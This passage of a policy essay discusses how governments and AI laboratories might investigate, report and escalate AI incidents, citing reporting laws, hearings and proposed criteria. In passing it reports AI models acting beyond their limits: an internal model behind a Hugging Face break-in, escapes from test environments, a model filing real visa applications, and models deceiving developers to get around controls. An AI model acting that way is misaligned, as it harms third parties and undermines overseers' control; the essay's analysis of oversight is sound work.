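An independent investigation would help prevent misdirected constraints, because no permanent rule would be made until someone outside the company had worked out what failed. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. METR's president made a similar case at the September Senate hearing, saying that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

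Companies now largely control access to those facts. OpenAI chose which week of the Hugging Face incident outside researchers would study. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear at the hearing. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but made no redactions. It was less open in November, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

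That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from an investigator with a duty of confidentiality. A body like the National Transportation Safety Board could demand all the records and publish only what was safe.

The main weakness of investigating AI incidents like transport accidents would be slowness. A major transport investigation often takes a year or more, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model several times. A short factual report within a month would help lawmakers in the meantime. Investigators might also accept a familiar explanation too readily, or depend on the companies for expertise. After an episode like Fable 5, they would need to examine the government's decision as well as the company's.

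### Cost tests and scheduled reviews

Under the backfit rule, the US nuclear regulator must justify most new requirements on existing plants by weighing their benefits against their costs. An AI regulator could do the same before making an interim limit permanent. It would then have to count losses that are easy to overlook, such as the harmless coding requests that a stricter filter blocks.

This would work fairly well for frequent, moderate harms. For a possible catastrophe, the answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody knows, so an official could justify almost any rule by choosing a high enough figure. Companies could also exaggerate their costs, so both officials and companies should have to publish their assumptions.

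Regulators would need to review AI rules more often than most others. A filter that blocks something dangerous this year may be useless next year if free tools can provide it, while a new model may need a stricter filter. A review after each major model release would make more sense than one every five years. Kroll and colleagues warn about "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation produces the right documents without reducing any risk. A review is less likely to become symbolic if someone has to retest the filter on both harmful and harmless requests.

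### Reporting incidents and near misses

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the State Department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic told the government about them itself.

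An incident like this is useful because it reveals a fault before anyone gets hurt. If only 1 in 50 such escapes does serious harm, and companies report only the harmful ones, there is a 36% chance that a regulator won't hear about any of the first 50.

Existing rules set short deadlines. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare several of them:

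| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

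These deadlines apply only to events that the law counts as incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that under SB 53 and the AI Act, an event mostly counts only once harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model is a critical incident only if it leads to harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are not incident reports.

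The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it would probably not cover an internal prototype like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Neither law seems to require reporting incidents like the visa applications. Both therefore undercorrect for the most prominent kind of incident in 2026.

After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

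A broader duty to report could discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a careful company detects 9 of its 10 incidents and a careless one detects 6 of its 30. If both report every incident they detect, the careless company will look safer. Regulators could reduce this problem by also collecting the number of test runs and checking how well each company monitors its runs. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should also help. A very short deadline will produce mistaken first reports, so companies should be able to send a brief notice and correct it later.

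### Agreed escalation criteria

Escalation criteria determine which reports need an urgent response. SB 53 counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is clear, but Gomez and colleagues point out that it would miss a moderately severe event, such as a cyber breach that affected 10,000 users and led to documented psychological harm. One of the AI Act's criteria, by contrast, is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, which a company can't easily detect in its data.

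Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, would be enough on its own, even if no one was harmed. The criteria also allow small incidents with a shared cause to be combined, as EU financial rules already do. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, classifying five as needing escalation and two as needing an alert, and discarding the other three. This was a useful check for gaps but not a test of accuracy, since the same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them.

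Some harm never takes the form of an incident. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in such figures, as banks do with fraud. The figures should be compared with a fixed level, not with the previous month's. An alarm that sounded only when the number rose 20% in a month would miss a rise of 10% every month, which would more than triple the number in a year. Such a rule would build in the normalisation of deviance.

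### What laboratories can do alone

Laboratories can adopt many of these measures without waiting for a law.

| Measure | What a laboratory can do alone | What needs law |
|---|---|---|
| Interim limits | Publish the conditions for ending its own pauses | Expiry dates and appeals for government orders |
| Investigation | Give outside experts full access | Power to demand records from an unwilling company |
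| Cost tests and reviews | Measure what each filter blocks | A duty on regulators to review their rules |
| Reporting | Share near misses with other companies | A duty to report, and protection for employees who do |
| Escalation | Decide in advance what will stop a test | The same minimum thresholds for every company |

Kroll and colleagues give a good example of a voluntary limit from large technology companies. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that "error budget", they postpone new features. Managers can overrule the limit but must explain why afterwards. An AI laboratory could similarly decide that, after two escapes from a test environment in three months, it would stop all such tests until it found the cause.

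The error budget works partly because downtime costs the company money. Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside when the harm falls on other people and caution would let a competitor get ahead. Even a company that means to keep its promise may be too lenient in judging whether it has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

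Liability can put outside pressure on companies without prescribing a technical remedy. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". A company that had to pay for its models' break-ins would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them. But no company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and a near miss would cost the company responsible little or nothing. Liability is therefore weakest for the harms that are hardest to reverse, and governments would still need reporting rules and the power to halt dangerous systems.
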